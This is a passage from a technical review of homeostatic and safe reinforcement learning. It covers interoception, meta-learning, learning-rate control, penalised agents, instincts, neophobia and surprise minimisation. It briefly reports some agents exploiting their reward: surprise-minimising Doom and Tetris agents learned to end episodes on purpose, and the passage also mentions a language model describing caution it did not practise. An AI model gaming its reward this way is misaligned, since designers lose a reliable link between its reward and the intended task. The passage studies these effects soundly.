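The agent recovers as long as $gk$ is between 0 and 2. With $k=0.5$, a berry can therefore have any strength above zero and below four times its old effect, if the agent has time to recover. Interoception lets the agent do this without new learning. If berries become half as nourishing, an agent that eats until its energy is back on target will eat more of them, while one that has learned to eat three berries a day will slowly starve.

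Interoception is dangerous once the effect of eating is reversed, because the agent eats more as its energy falls. In the table, the agent dies after four steps, but it would have lived for 16 if it had ignored its hunger and lost 0.05 per step. An agent that kept its energy on target very well before the reversal may die faster than a less responsive one, because it reacts more strongly to a deficit.

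A policy that responds to changes in the body can avoid this trap. An agent could continue what it is doing while its drive falls and switch to something else when its drive rises, rather than eat whenever its energy is low. It would then stop after one harmful bite, even if no berry had harmed it before. This rule needs at least two readings to compare, and it fails when the harm comes late or when another cause, such as cold, raises the drive at the same moment. An agent that predicts its own internal readings could also notice that a bite did not have the expected effect.

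None of these methods helps before the first harmful bite if the berry looks the same as before. A fair test of reversed effects therefore has to leave the agent enough reserves to survive until it discovers the change. If it needs three bites to recognise the reversal and the second one kills it, we can't tell whether it would have stopped.

### Remembering where the food was

An agent with frozen weights can still adapt by remembering what happened the last few times it tried to eat. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) tested whether homeostatic reward could train an agent to do this, which is called meta-reinforcement learning.

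The agent has one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0 and viability bounds at −1 and 1. At each step it can rest or try one of three sources, only one of which contains food. Trying that source yields a meal 90% of the time. Every step uses 0.05 units of energy, and a meal adds 0.12. The food moves with a probability of 0.01 per step, so it moves about 20 times in a full test of 2,000 steps.

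An agent that keeps trying an empty source will starve within 20 steps of leaving the set point. Choosing among the sources at random only postpones starvation, because the agent then finds food on 30% of its tries and gains an average of 0.036 per step, less than the 0.05 it uses. To survive, it has to notice that the food has moved and look for it.

One failed attempt is weak evidence that the food has moved, since the right source also fails one time in ten. If the agent has just eaten from a source and its next attempt there fails, the probability of a move is only 9%. A second failure in a row raises it to 53% and a third to 92%. By then the agent has lost 0.15 units of energy, which it can easily tolerate if it started near its set point.

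Yoshida gave the agent a recurrent network that received its energy reading and its own previous action. At regular intervals in training, Yoshida fixed the weights and measured how long the agent survived. It survived longer than a comparison agent that wasn't given its previous action, and longer still when it received its last four energy readings instead of only the latest. The comparison agent survived for long only when the food happened to stay in one place. It could tell from a fall in energy that an attempt had failed, but not which source it had tried.

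A third kind of agent, which also received its last reward as an input, learned most efficiently and quickly reached the maximum of 2,000 steps. Yoshida attributes this to homeostatic agents having to work out their reward from at least two energy readings, which would also explain why four readings were better than one.

The agent adapted without any change to its weights, but the food had moved throughout training, so the agent had already learned a routine for finding it again. No source had ever been harmful. If a tester made one of them poisonous, so that it removed 0.12 units instead of adding them, each bite would leave the agent 0.17 units lower in total. An agent that treated these bites as ordinary failures and moved on after three would survive if it started at its set point, but not if it started at −0.5. A hungry agent has the most reason to keep trying sources, so it may well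 encounter the poison when it is least able to survive it.

### Changing how fast the agent learns

An agent that keeps learning can also correct its values, and its learning rate determines how much harm it suffers before then. Suppose that eating a berry has a learned value of 0.1 but now brings a reward of −0.1, with no later effects. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls below zero after seven bites. At a rate of 0.5, this takes two bites, but the agent would also abandon a good bush after two unlucky bites.

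Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and adjusts its own learning rate in response to them. The network can "ingest" or reject each digit. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 can lower the learning rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 can raise it. To decide, the network simulates itself on recently seen images with the changed rate and with the current one, and it ingests the digit only if the changed rate makes it more accurate. The network is related to homeostatic agents but isn't one itself, because it has no set point and no drive-reduction reward.

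Man and colleagues criticised earlier homeostatic networks for keeping arbitrary values in range when those values had no effect on how well the network worked. In their own design, a bad decision worsens the network's learning rate, which can lead to more bad decisions.

To test adaptation, Man and colleagues repeatedly swapped the labels of two random digits. After a swap of 0 and 9, for example, images of a 0 counted as nines and raised the learning rate instead of lowering it. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 combine a digit that lowers the rate with one that raises it, so a little over half of all swaps reverse both digits' effects. In the fastest condition, they made 500 swaps per epoch, or one for every 100 images.

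In that condition, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. The constant rate was the most accurate in stable conditions, but the self-regulating network was only slightly worse at up to about 10 swaps per epoch. When periods of rapid and slow change alternated, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate in the rapid periods but did not lower it afterwards, which may explain its relatively poor accuracy in later slow periods.

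These results show that faster learning helps in a changing world, but they don't establish that vulnerability is the best way to achieve it. Man and colleagues compared their method with a constant learning rate and a randomly drifting one, and a higher constant rate might have closed some of the gap. They did not compare it with standard optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the size of each learning step automatically.

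The network also had more help than an agent facing a reversed berry. It received the correct label after every image, and Man and colleagues acknowledge that it never had to learn from an image pattern it had not already seen. In their published pseudocode, the change in learning rate follows the network's own classification of the digit. If the network mistakes a 9 for a 0 and accepts the digit, its learning rate falls as it predicted, whereas a berry affects the body in the same way whatever the agent predicts.

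### Changing the reward itself

Under drive reduction, the reward for eating a berry changes as soon as the berry's effect on the body changes. A reward attached directly to the berry stays the same, so an agent that gets a point for every berry will keep earning points even when the berries are killing it.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) studied agents that could change a reward of this kind. The agents, called Ents, live in a simulated 3D world where they eat plants, reproduce and die of starvation or old age. They receive separate rewards for eating, having offspring and collecting coins, and a penalty of 1 for dying early. The coins are useless, but each brings a reward of 0.3.

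Bailey gradually increased the supply of coins until the Ents spent so much time collecting them that they neglected food and reproduction. With fixed rewards, all 80 populations collapsed, including those that could keep learning or evolve. The penalty for early death did not save them, because they died out before discovering that collecting fewer coins would have brought more reward.

In other populations, mothers passed on modified rewards to their offspring. Each mother compared the reward she had collected from coins with an inherited value for the normal amount at her age. Her offspring received a slightly higher reward for coins if she had collected more than that, and a slightly lower one if she had collected less. When populations could change their rewards but not their genes, 10 of 12 survived a fast increase in coins and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. The reward for a coin fell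 from 0.3 to about 0.04.

This rule worked even though the most eager collectors passed on an even higher reward for collecting. Those Ents had fewer offspring, so the lower rewards of the others spread through the population. The correction therefore came largely from differences in reproduction, and individual Ents did not need to recognise that coins were harming them.

Bailey then made the coins, which the Ents already had a strong habit of collecting, poisonous. Picking one up now reduced an Ent's energy and its chance of reproducing. The weaker poison removed 0.5 units of energy, half of an Ent's store at birth, and 9 of 12 populations survived a slow increase in its supply. The stronger poison removed 2 units and its supply grew faster, and all 12 populations died out. Because Bailey changed both the poison's strength and how fast its supply grew, the results don't show which caused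 more populations to die out.

A final experiment introduced items that the Ents had never met. Their reward function already included a value for these items, which was close to zero. When the items were useless coins, the reward stayed near zero and the Ents ignored them. When the items were "vitamins" that increased energy and reproduction, the reward rose to its maximum and the Ents gathered where the vitamins fell. Bailey did not try poison as a new item. If the Ents had ignored it, that would have been weak evidence that they recognised a threat, because they also ignored the harmless coins.

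## Do agents penalised for danger avoid it in new settings?

Designers can teach an agent to avoid danger without giving it an internal balance to keep, by subtracting reward whenever it touches lava, hits an obstacle or gets caught. These penalised agents are the natural comparison for homeostatic ones. If penalised agents avoid danger in new settings just as well, a homeostatic reward adds nothing to an agent's safety in those settings.

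The two kinds of reward differ most when the agent meets a hazard the designer did not penalise. If the designer penalised only lava, a penalised agent loses no reward in acid, while a homeostatic agent's drive still rises. This helps the homeostatic agent if it is still learning. If its weights are frozen, its only advantage is that it can observe its own injury.

### Lava in unseen grids

Kenton and colleagues (2019) used five-by-five grids, each with one goal square worth +1 and one lava square worth −1. An episode ended when the agent reached either square, or after 50 steps with a reward of 0. In one version, the agent saw the whole map. In a harder version, it uncovered the map through a three-by-three window as it moved. After training, each agent had one attempt at each unseen grid, with no further learning.

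A standard DQN agent trained on 1,000 grids still walked into lava in some grids it had not seen. The agent had met lava in training, but it had not learned a simple rule such as "stay off red squares", which would have worked in every grid. More varied training might have taught it such a rule. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study of similar grids in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 of them.

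Two additions made the agents much safer. One was an ensemble of nine separately trained networks, whose value estimates the agent averaged before choosing a move. In one unseen grid, one of the networks used alone would have moved the agent left into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move. All nine networks had trained with the same penalty, and averaging could not have increased it. Some of the deaths must therefore have come from errors in individual networks rather than from too small a penalty.

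The other addition was a danger classifier. Kenton and colleagues recorded whether each action in training led straight into lava, and trained a separate network to predict this. In the test, the classifier blocked any action it rated as too dangerous, and the agent tried its next-best action instead. Agents with the classifier entered lava less often, but after training on more than 100 grids they also reached the goal less often than the standard agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the classifier blocked harmless moves.

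### When the fatal step comes early

The same researchers then tried a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps toward a coin. They trained agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and tested them on new ones. Combining five agents gave no clear gain over a single agent, apart from a slight improvement after training on 10 levels.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grids, the fatal action comes one step before the lava. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and can't save itself in mid-air, so it has to recognise a bad jump before it takes off. The five agents' value estimates, including how much they disagreed, helped predict a death one step ahead but were less useful ten steps ahead.

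The rewards may also have encouraged some of the jumps. Kenton and colleagues counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and falling into lava as a catastrophe, but the agent lost 5 points for either. Suppose an agent is stuck at a wide pit and has a 10% chance of clearing it and reaching the coin, worth +5. Without discounting, which is how the researchers define the task, the jump is worth

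$$0.1\times5+0.9\times(-5)=-4$$

and waiting is worth −5, so the agent should jump. In the grid world, the same gamble would be worth −0.8 and waiting would be worth 0. Some of the deaths in CoinRun could therefore have been sensible gambles under the reward the agents received.

### Why safety may transfer worse than skill

More recent experiments have found that agents can transfer a skill to a new task without transferring the safe way to perform it. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to fly a simulated quadcopter by imitating a teacher that ignored danger, and another by imitating a teacher that avoided a fixed set of forbidden cubes. On targets from training, both networks copied their teachers closely, with errors of 0.33 for the unsafe teacher and 0.61 for the safe one. On new targets, the errors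 rose to 24.8 and 144.7, even though the cubes were in the same places as in training.

The safe teacher is harder to copy because a small change in the target's position can cause a large change in its heading. Suppose a cube two metres wide stands five metres ahead, and the target is ten metres ahead, directly behind it. If the target moves 20 centimetres from left to right, a quadcopter that ignores the cube changes its heading by about one degree. A quadcopter that takes the shortest way round the cube switches from passing it on the left to passing it on the right, which changes its heading by about 23 degrees. A network trained on only a few targets may not learn where that switch happens.

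Slutzky and colleagues prove a related result for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control and a disturbance. They compare the best controller for ordinary conditions, $K_{\text{unsafe}}$, with one designed for the worst possible disturbances, $K_{\text{safe}}$. The Lipschitz constant, written Lip, is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. Under certain technical conditions,

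$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\ \text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $\lVert A\rVert$ measures how much of the present state carries over to the next step, $\lVert B\rVert$ how strongly the controls act, and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ how lightly their use is penalised. The number $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how nearly all three effects are largest in the same direction of the system. If $\alpha$, $\lVert B\rVert$ and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ are all 1, the fraction is $1/(6\lVert A\rVert)$. It equals 1.7 when $\lVert A\rVert$ is 0.1 but only 0.67 when $\lVert A\rVert$ is 0.25, so the theorem doesn't always guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive to the task. The safe controller was consistently more sensitive in the systems that Slutzky and colleagues simulated.

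The networks' errors measure the distance from the teacher's actions, so a harmless detour can count as much as flying into a cube. The networks also learned only by imitation and were never penalised. An agent that had hit the cubes in training might have learned something more general.

### The same danger in a different body

Penalised agents can also fail when the danger stays the same but the body changes. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight algorithms for training agents to recommend insulin and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Each trains an agent to maximise reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. The agents kept their training patients' glucose at safe levels but often failed with new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin in ways the agents could not observe directly.

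Kwon and colleagues restored much of the lost safety without retraining the agents. They added a shield, a separate program that uses a patient's history to forecast glucose after each likely action and makes the agent less likely to choose dangerous actions. With two of the strongest algorithms, the shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%.

The shield depends on limits its designers set. If glucose falls below 60 milligrams per decilitre, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates, whatever the forecast. Between 60 and 80, it stops using forecasts, because small forecast errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. The shield therefore had to learn how each new body behaves, but not which levels are dangerous. The task resembles homeostasis because glucose has a healthy range, but the body at risk is the patient's, not the agent's.

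### Hidden, larger and unfamiliar hazards

Some penalised agents can adapt to new hazard layouts by remembering their collisions. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), an agent crosses a grid of 81 squares, 25 of which may hold obstacles. It observes its own position but not the obstacles or the goal. The obstacles cluster near the centre in training and near the edges in the test. Its weights stay frozen, but its network receives a history of earlier moves, rewards and collision penalties in the same layout.

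Collisions became rarer over successive episodes as the history grew. The agent couldn't have known where the first obstacles were, so it began avoiding obstacles only after it had hit some. In training, it had learned how to use a record of collisions, much as the homeostatic foraging agent described earlier had learned to search for food that moved. A comparison method that adjusted its weights during the test, but didn't use this history to choose its actions, did not reduce its violations.

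Moeini and colleagues also told their agent how much collision penalty it was allowed in each episode. With a higher limit, it took more risks and collected more reward. Its caution therefore depended partly on the limit the user chose, and a tester who saw the agent only at a low limit could mistake that caution for a fixed concern for safety.

Agents can also avoid larger versions of a hazard than they met in training. In *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025), a simulated robot arm trained with forbidden boxes 0.16 units wide and then avoided boxes up to 0.24 units wide without retraining. It did at least as well as the best rival method, which needed retraining for each new size. The same approach handled mazes with more forbidden regions than the agent had met in training. These tests varied the size and number of forbidden regions but not the type of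 hazard.

*EnvTrap* (2026) comes closer to testing hazards never met in training. The researchers trained a guard, a model that helps robots and other embodied agents avoid harmful actions, and then asked GPT-5 to invent hazards without showing it the guard's training data. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the agent opens the drawer. In the other, an object stands in the path of a door. The guard's avoidance carried over to both hazards without further training.

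For each hazard, the researchers also built a control scene with the same objects in harmless positions, which would show whether the guard was reacting only to the objects themselves. But the guard was trained by fine-tuning, which normally starts from a model already trained on a lot of other data, so it may have started with information about how doors and drawers move. A homeostatic agent trained only in a simulated field has no such information.

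### Fear learned from examples

An agent can also learn about a danger from examples. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez and colleagues used a task in which entering one area ends the episode without any penalty. They trained a separate network on 38 short sequences that approached the area and 38 that did not. This network penalised the agent whenever its last few steps resembled an approach closely enough to pass a threshold.

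Without the fear signal, episodes lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. With it, they lasted 129 steps at a low threshold, 135 at a middle one and 108 at a high one, which penalised only very close matches. The agents rarely reached the goal in any of these conditions, so the longer episodes show that they survived longer, not that they learned to do the task safely.

An earlier version of the fear signal, which used single images instead of sequences, shortened episodes to 61 steps. It constantly gave the agent a small penalty, which encouraged it to end the episode early, just as a reward equal to minus the drive does. In every version, the examples showed the dangerous area itself, so the tests didn't include a hazard that was absent from training.

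### Instincts that carry over to new tasks

Animals have some fears that they don't need to learn, and Grbic and Risi tried to give artificial agents something similar. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, each agent has a policy network that learns during its lifetime and an instinct network that changes only through simulated evolution. The instinct produces its own action $a_I$ and a number $s$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the policy's action $a_P$ to let through:

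$$a = s\,a_P+(1-s)\,a_I$$

If $s$ is 1, the policy has full control, and if it is 0, the instinct takes over. (The agent uses a separate $s$ for each direction of movement.)

The agent had to find one of four goals without being told which, and it lost 10 points for each step it spent in any of four forbidden zones. Agents with an evolved instinct entered the zones 0.05 times on average while learning, compared with 75.9 times for agents that learned from scratch. Agents with an evolved policy but no instinct were just as safe, at 0.03, but did not get nearly as close to the goals, so an agent can have few violations and still achieve little.

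The instinct also worked less well with an unfamiliar partner. When Grbic and Risi paired it with a random policy, violations rose to 33.4. The agents had evolved with the same four goals and zones, so the experiment showed that an agent could relearn familiar tasks safely.

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, tested a more demanding kind of transfer. They first trained a policy to reach a target in a world without hazards. Then they froze it, added hazards and trained an instinct to correct it. Finally, they combined this instinct with an untrained policy, which had to learn to press buttons or push a box. The instinct's reward at each step was

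$$(1-hH)\,m\,r\,D$$

where $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, $m$ is the share of control left to the policy, and $r$ is the progress toward the target. Grbic and Risi set $H$ to 100 and $D$ to 15. If the policy has full control and makes progress of 0.01, the instinct earns +0.15 in a safe place and −14.85 in a hazard. It earns most when it interferes only where it has to. Moving away from the target inside a hazard also earns a large positive reward, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the formula can reward an agent for backing out.

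In the button task, agents with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions over a training run of about 64,500 episodes. Agents without it had far more, including those that had already practised avoiding the same hazards on the first task. The instinct therefore carried hazard avoidance over to a new task and a new policy.

The agents had a big advantage, however, because each type of object had its own set of distance sensors, including one set reserved for hazards. Any signal from those sensors meant danger, so the instinct did not need to distinguish dangerous objects from safe ones. Grbic and Risi state that they assume hazards look the same to the agent in every task. If a tester added acid that did not register on the hazard sensors, the instinct would have no signal to react to.

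A homeostatic agent that walks round familiar fire while doing a new task matches what a penalised agent with an instinct could do in 2021. To show that homeostatic reward adds something, it would have to do better than a penalised agent that has such an instinct, has the same senses and met the same hazards in training.

### Mice and a robotic predator

Han and colleagues claim that learning agents lack a self-preservation instinct. In their experiment, eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena to reach water while a robot hunted them and blasted them with air if it caught them. In a simulated copy of the arena, the agents received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. The main agent, TD-MPC2, learned a world model and used it to plan three steps ahead.

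The mice and the agent succeeded about equally often but behaved very differently. Han and colleagues then made two changes, described below, to make the agent more like a mouse.

| Measure | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reached the goal without being caught | 86% | about 80% | not given |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% | not given |
| Paths that followed the walls | about 70% | 0% | not given |
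| Runs with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The mice also learned faster from being caught. They avoided the robot immediately after one air blast and kept avoiding it, while the agents typically needed several blasts.

One of the changes multiplied the negative rewards in the agent's stored experiences by 200. The agent then took more varied paths and followed the walls more, but it still did not wait at the entrance.

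Han and colleagues next tried surprise minimisation, which penalises an agent for reaching states it did not expect. They measured surprise as the error in the world model's predictions. The agent still did not wait, and the surprise penalty seemed to cancel some of the benefit of the larger capture penalty. They attribute this to the surprise penalty discouraging all unexpected changes, including an escape from danger to safety.

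The change that finally produced waiting penalised states in which the choice of action matters a great deal. The agent estimates the value $Q$ of many possible actions in the next state, $s'$, and learns from the target

$$r+\gamma\left[Q(s',\pi(s'))-\alpha\,\text{Var}_a\,Q(s',a)\right]$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action its policy would choose, Var is the variance of the estimates and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that near the predator half the actions are worth 0.9 and half are worth −1. The variance is about 0.9, so with $\alpha$ at 0.2 the state's value falls from 0.9 to 0.72. In a quiet corner where every action is worth 0.8, there is no variance and the value stays at 0.8. The agent now prefers the corner, even though its best action near the predator is worth more.

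The rise in overlap from 20.9% to 86.1% overstates how mouse-like the agent became. The measure records which places the agent and the mice visited, but not how often. Han and colleagues also combined the paths of two modified agents, trained with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 0.2. Two agents with different habits can cover more ground than one. The modified agents still used the centre of the arena more than the mice did. Training was unstable, and cautious behaviour appeared only under particular settings, so the researchers describe the method as a proof of concept.

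### Did the agents lack a self-preservation instinct?

For the original agents, the penalty for being caught was as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so crossing was better than staying at the entrance whenever the chance of success was above 50%. At 80%, the expected reward without discounting was $0.8-0.2=0.6$, compared with 0 for staying put. Han and colleagues chose equal amounts because water and a puff of air are both fairly mild stimuli. Agents that crossed risked only a mild penalty, so their choice doesn't show that they were reckless with their lives.

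Their hurry is harder to justify. The agent's discount factor was 0.995, so taking 14 steps instead of 7 reduced the value of the goal by only about 3%. Suppose that capture ends a run and comes as late as success would have. The direct route, with an 80% success rate, is then worth

$$(0.8-0.2)\times0.995^{7}\approx0.58$$

A route twice as long would be worth as much as the direct one if its success rate were just over 81%, and would be worth 0.67 at the mice's rate of 86%. The direct route was therefore the right choice only if waiting and taking detours would have prevented very few captures. This may have been true in the simulation, where the robot moves to random hidden places when it can't see its prey. Otherwise, the agent had failed to learn the best policy for its reward. A success rate for the modified agent would help decide between these explanations, because it would show whether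 caution made the agent safer.

Raising the capture penalty to 200, with a reward of 1, made crossing worthwhile only if the chance of capture was below about 0.5%. Wall-following under this reward therefore doesn't show that the agent gained an instinct it had lacked. Han and colleagues suggest that standard agents take risks because they have no concept of permanent death, but their result shows that a larger capture penalty can change an agent's behaviour without such a concept.

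Mice are also an odd benchmark for how cautious an agent should be. Their evolved fears may lead them to treat the robot as deadly, even though the worst it can do is blow air. Judged by the reward the agents received, the mice may have been too careful. When Han and colleagues trained another standard algorithm on recordings of the mice, it reproduced their waiting, so learning agents can acquire such habits if their training contains them. None of the agents faced a new kind of predator.

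Han and colleagues also tested ChatGPT-4o, a language model from 2024, in fewer runs because of the cost. At each step, the model received a picture of the arena and a description of the task, and replied with a move and a short explanation. It wrote that it was moving cautiously, but it entered the arena without waiting and dodged the predator only after the predator came into view. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT-4o's model of the world may lack something like anxiety or fear.

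The prompt, which the paper describes as neutral, told the model to reach the goal, asked for exactly one move per reply and never mentioned waiting as an option. Its sample answer also mentioned avoiding obstacles and keeping away from the predator, so the model may have copied its cautious wording from the example. The prompt gave no penalty for being caught, so the model had to infer how much risk was acceptable.

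## Can caution toward anything new pass for a survival disposition?

An agent that keeps away from an acid pool may be avoiding acid, or it may be avoiding everything it has never seen. If acid is the only new thing in the test, both produce the same behaviour. Several standard machine learning methods produce general caution, and most of them work without any information about what damages the agent's body.

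*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) distinguishes two abilities that an agent needs to stay alive while it learns. Safe exploration means acting cautiously in an uncertain world. Self-preservation means detecting that something is wrong inside the body, such as an injury in an animal or a fault in a robot, and changing behaviour in response. Caution toward anything new belongs to safe exploration. It can protect an agent before its first contact with a hazard, while its internal variables are still normal, whereas self-preservation can begin only once the body has changed. Mahajan and Seymour found very few frameworks that handle both.

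### Low starting values

The simplest source of caution is a low starting value. If an agent stores a separate value for each object, the designer can start them all at −0.2. Walking past an object is worth 0, so the agent leaves every new object alone. Mahajan and Seymour explain animals' fear of new things (neophobia) this way, and cite studies linking it to dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain.

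This caution can last forever. If a new fruit would bring a reward of 0.21 and the learning rate is 0.1, seven bites would raise the fruit's value above zero. But an agent that always picks the option with the highest value never takes the first bite, so it never learns that the fruit is safe. Animals instead approach a strange object, retreat and approach again. Mahajan and Seymour say a single fixed starting value can't explain this behavior. They describe a proposal in which an animal has several value functions with different starting values, and its current belief about the threat determines how much each one counts.

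Lasting fear has drawbacks besides the missed fruit. According to *Neophobia in 10 ungulate species*, neophobic animals are more easily stressed in new situations, which may raise their mortality, and they may use more energy watching for danger.

A pessimistic start can still help an agent last longer. In Maass's simulation of floor layers, an agent that started out expecting untried work to be very harmful lasted until age 61.6 on average, two years longer than the agent that had to learn from remembered pain. Its career output was slightly lower (35.3 against 36.1). Maass notes that the cautious agent already knew which work was gentlest. Some of its advantage may have come from that knowledge rather than from caution.

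In a neural network, low starting values are hard to preserve. Each update also changes the network's estimates for objects the agent hasn't met, so training on good food can raise the estimated value of an unfamiliar fruit. One alternative is to measure the agent's uncertainty and penalise it directly.

### A new poison and a new food

A designer can estimate uncertainty by training several networks separately, as in the ensembles of Kenton and colleagues. The networks usually agree about familiar objects and disagree more about unfamiliar ones. An uncertainty penalty lowers the average estimate $\mu$ by a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much the networks disagree:

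$$Q_{\text{cautious}}=\mu-k\sigma$$

Suppose an agent's energy is 0.5 below its set point and its tissue is undamaged. Its drive is the sum of the squared deviations from its set points. It finds a familiar berry, a new food and a new poison. The berry and the new food would each restore 0.3 units of energy, for a reward of $0.5^2-0.2^2=0.21$. The poison would destroy 0.3 units of tissue integrity, for a reward of −0.09. The agent has five networks and a $k$ of 2.

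| Object | Five estimates | Average | Standard deviation | Cautious value | Actual reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar berry | 0.20, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| New food | 0.40, 0.00, 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| New poison | 0.30, −0.10, 0.20, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.18 | −0.09 |

If walking away is worth 0, the agent eats the berry and refuses both new objects. A tester who offered it only the poison would see it avoid a hazard it had never met. Without the penalty, it would eat all three.

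At a $k$ of 1, the cautious values become 0.06 for the new food and −0.04 for the poison, so the agent eats the food and refuses the poison. It chooses correctly by luck, though the choice looks like good judgement. None of the networks had any evidence about either object, and their guesses happened to be higher for the food. If the guesses had been reversed, the agent would have eaten the poison.

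The penalty becomes dangerous when the familiar berries run out. Starving would raise the agent's drive from 0.25 to 1, a loss of 0.75 before discounting. An agent that predicted this would try the new food, because −0.08 is better than −0.75. But if $k$ were above about 6.7, it would refuse the food and starve. An agent with a smaller $k$ might also starve if it had always found enough berries in training, because it might still value walking away at 0.

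The penalty also doesn't help against a poison that looks exactly like the familiar berry. All five networks learned from the same experience, so they would make the same mistake and predict a reward of about 0.21. Their disagreement would be tiny, and the agent would eat the poison.

An agent can also respond to uncertainty by asking for help. Kenton and colleagues studied this in their platform game, where a score

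$$U=a\mu+b\sigma$$

combined the average of five value estimates with their standard deviation. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the weight of each, and the idea was that the agent would call a human when the score indicated a coming death. Including the disagreement helped more after training on 10 levels than after training on 25. For an agent in front of an unknown fruit, a human who knew the fruit could prevent both poisoning and starvation.

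### Preferring predictable results

Mahajan and Seymour describe a method by Gehring and Precup that steers an agent toward situations where its predictions are accurate. It uses the temporal-difference error $\delta$, the amount by which an outcome differs from the agent's value estimate. An action's controllability is minus the average size of this error,

$$C(s,a)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\delta|\,\big]$$

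and the agent chooses actions by the score

$$Q(s,a)+\kappa\,C(s,a)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much predictability matters. One bush might always give a reward of 0.08, while another gives 0.2 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second bush is better on average, at 0.1, but the agent's prediction is wrong by 0.1 every time. With $\kappa$ at 1, its score is 0, so the agent goes to the first bush.

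This method makes an agent avoid new things only if the designer starts $C$ below 0. The agent learns $C$ from experience, and its maximum, 0, means perfectly predictable. If $C$ starts at 0, a pool of acid that the agent has never touched counts as perfectly predictable. A fire that always burns the agent by the same amount also ends up with a $C$ of 0, so only its low value $Q$ keeps the agent away.

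Mahajan and Seymour compare this method with a model of fear in animals. In the model, a running average of prediction errors determines how strongly a withdrawal reflex controls behaviour. When outcomes become predictable, the reflex loses influence and learned values take over. If the reflex stays in control after the uncertainty has gone, the animal keeps avoiding something it could have learned was safe. Mahajan and Seymour suggest this may help explain persistent avoidance in anxiety disorders.

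An agent can also be too pessimistic about its own future choices. In $\beta$-pessimistic Q-learning, the value of a state mixes its best and worst actions:

$$V_\beta(s)=(1-\beta)\max_a Q(s,a)+\beta\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In a corridor that ends in a fire worth −1, where the agent can always turn back for a value of 0, an ordinary agent, with $\beta$ at 0, gives every place a value of 0 because it expects to turn back in time. Without discounting, a place $n$ steps from the fire has a value of $-\beta^n$. Ten steps away, the value is −0.001 with $\beta$ at 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.9 it is −0.35, so the agent may refuse to enter the corridor. In a test with a similar but unfamiliar corridor, the agent might seem to have foreseen a danger when it was only expecting to make bad choices.

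### Minimising surprise

Some researchers have made familiarity itself the reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise. At each step, the agent's reward is

$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$ is how probable the new state is, judged by the states the agent has already visited in that episode. A state with a probability of one half brings −0.69, and one with a probability of 1% brings −4.6. The agent updates its estimate after every step, so a strange state becomes less surprising the longer the agent stays in it.

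Agents rewarded only for minimizing surprise learned to play Tetris almost perfectly and to dodge fireballs in the video game *Doom*. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. These worlds keep producing disorder, so an agent must act to keep its surroundings predictable. In a maze with pursuing enemies, agents learned to search for doors in unfamiliar places, accepting more surprise early on in return for a quiet room later, but only when they also received a bonus for exploring.

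*Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) presents surprise minimisation as a way to formalise homeostasis. But a surprise-minimising agent returns to what has been usual, whereas a homeostatic agent returns to a set point. If an agent's temperature has averaged 0.4 below normal during an episode, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bell-curve model that Berseth and colleagues used for their humanoid would give the first step at a normal temperature $(0.4/0.1)^2/2=8$ less reward than another step at that average. Under drive reduction, the same recovery would earn a reward of +0.16.

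Surprise minimisers can also learn to die. Berseth and colleagues report that agents in *Doom* learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new episode put them back in a familiar starting position. To prevent this, the researchers made the player invulnerable by turning on "god mode". In *Tetris*, the agents could lose quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower, so the researchers made the episode continue with an empty board after each loss. The agents' avoidance of danger in these games therefore depended partly on the designers ensuring that death couldn't end the episode. The *EVAAA* agents that ended their own episodes when they couldn't find food may have learned something similar.

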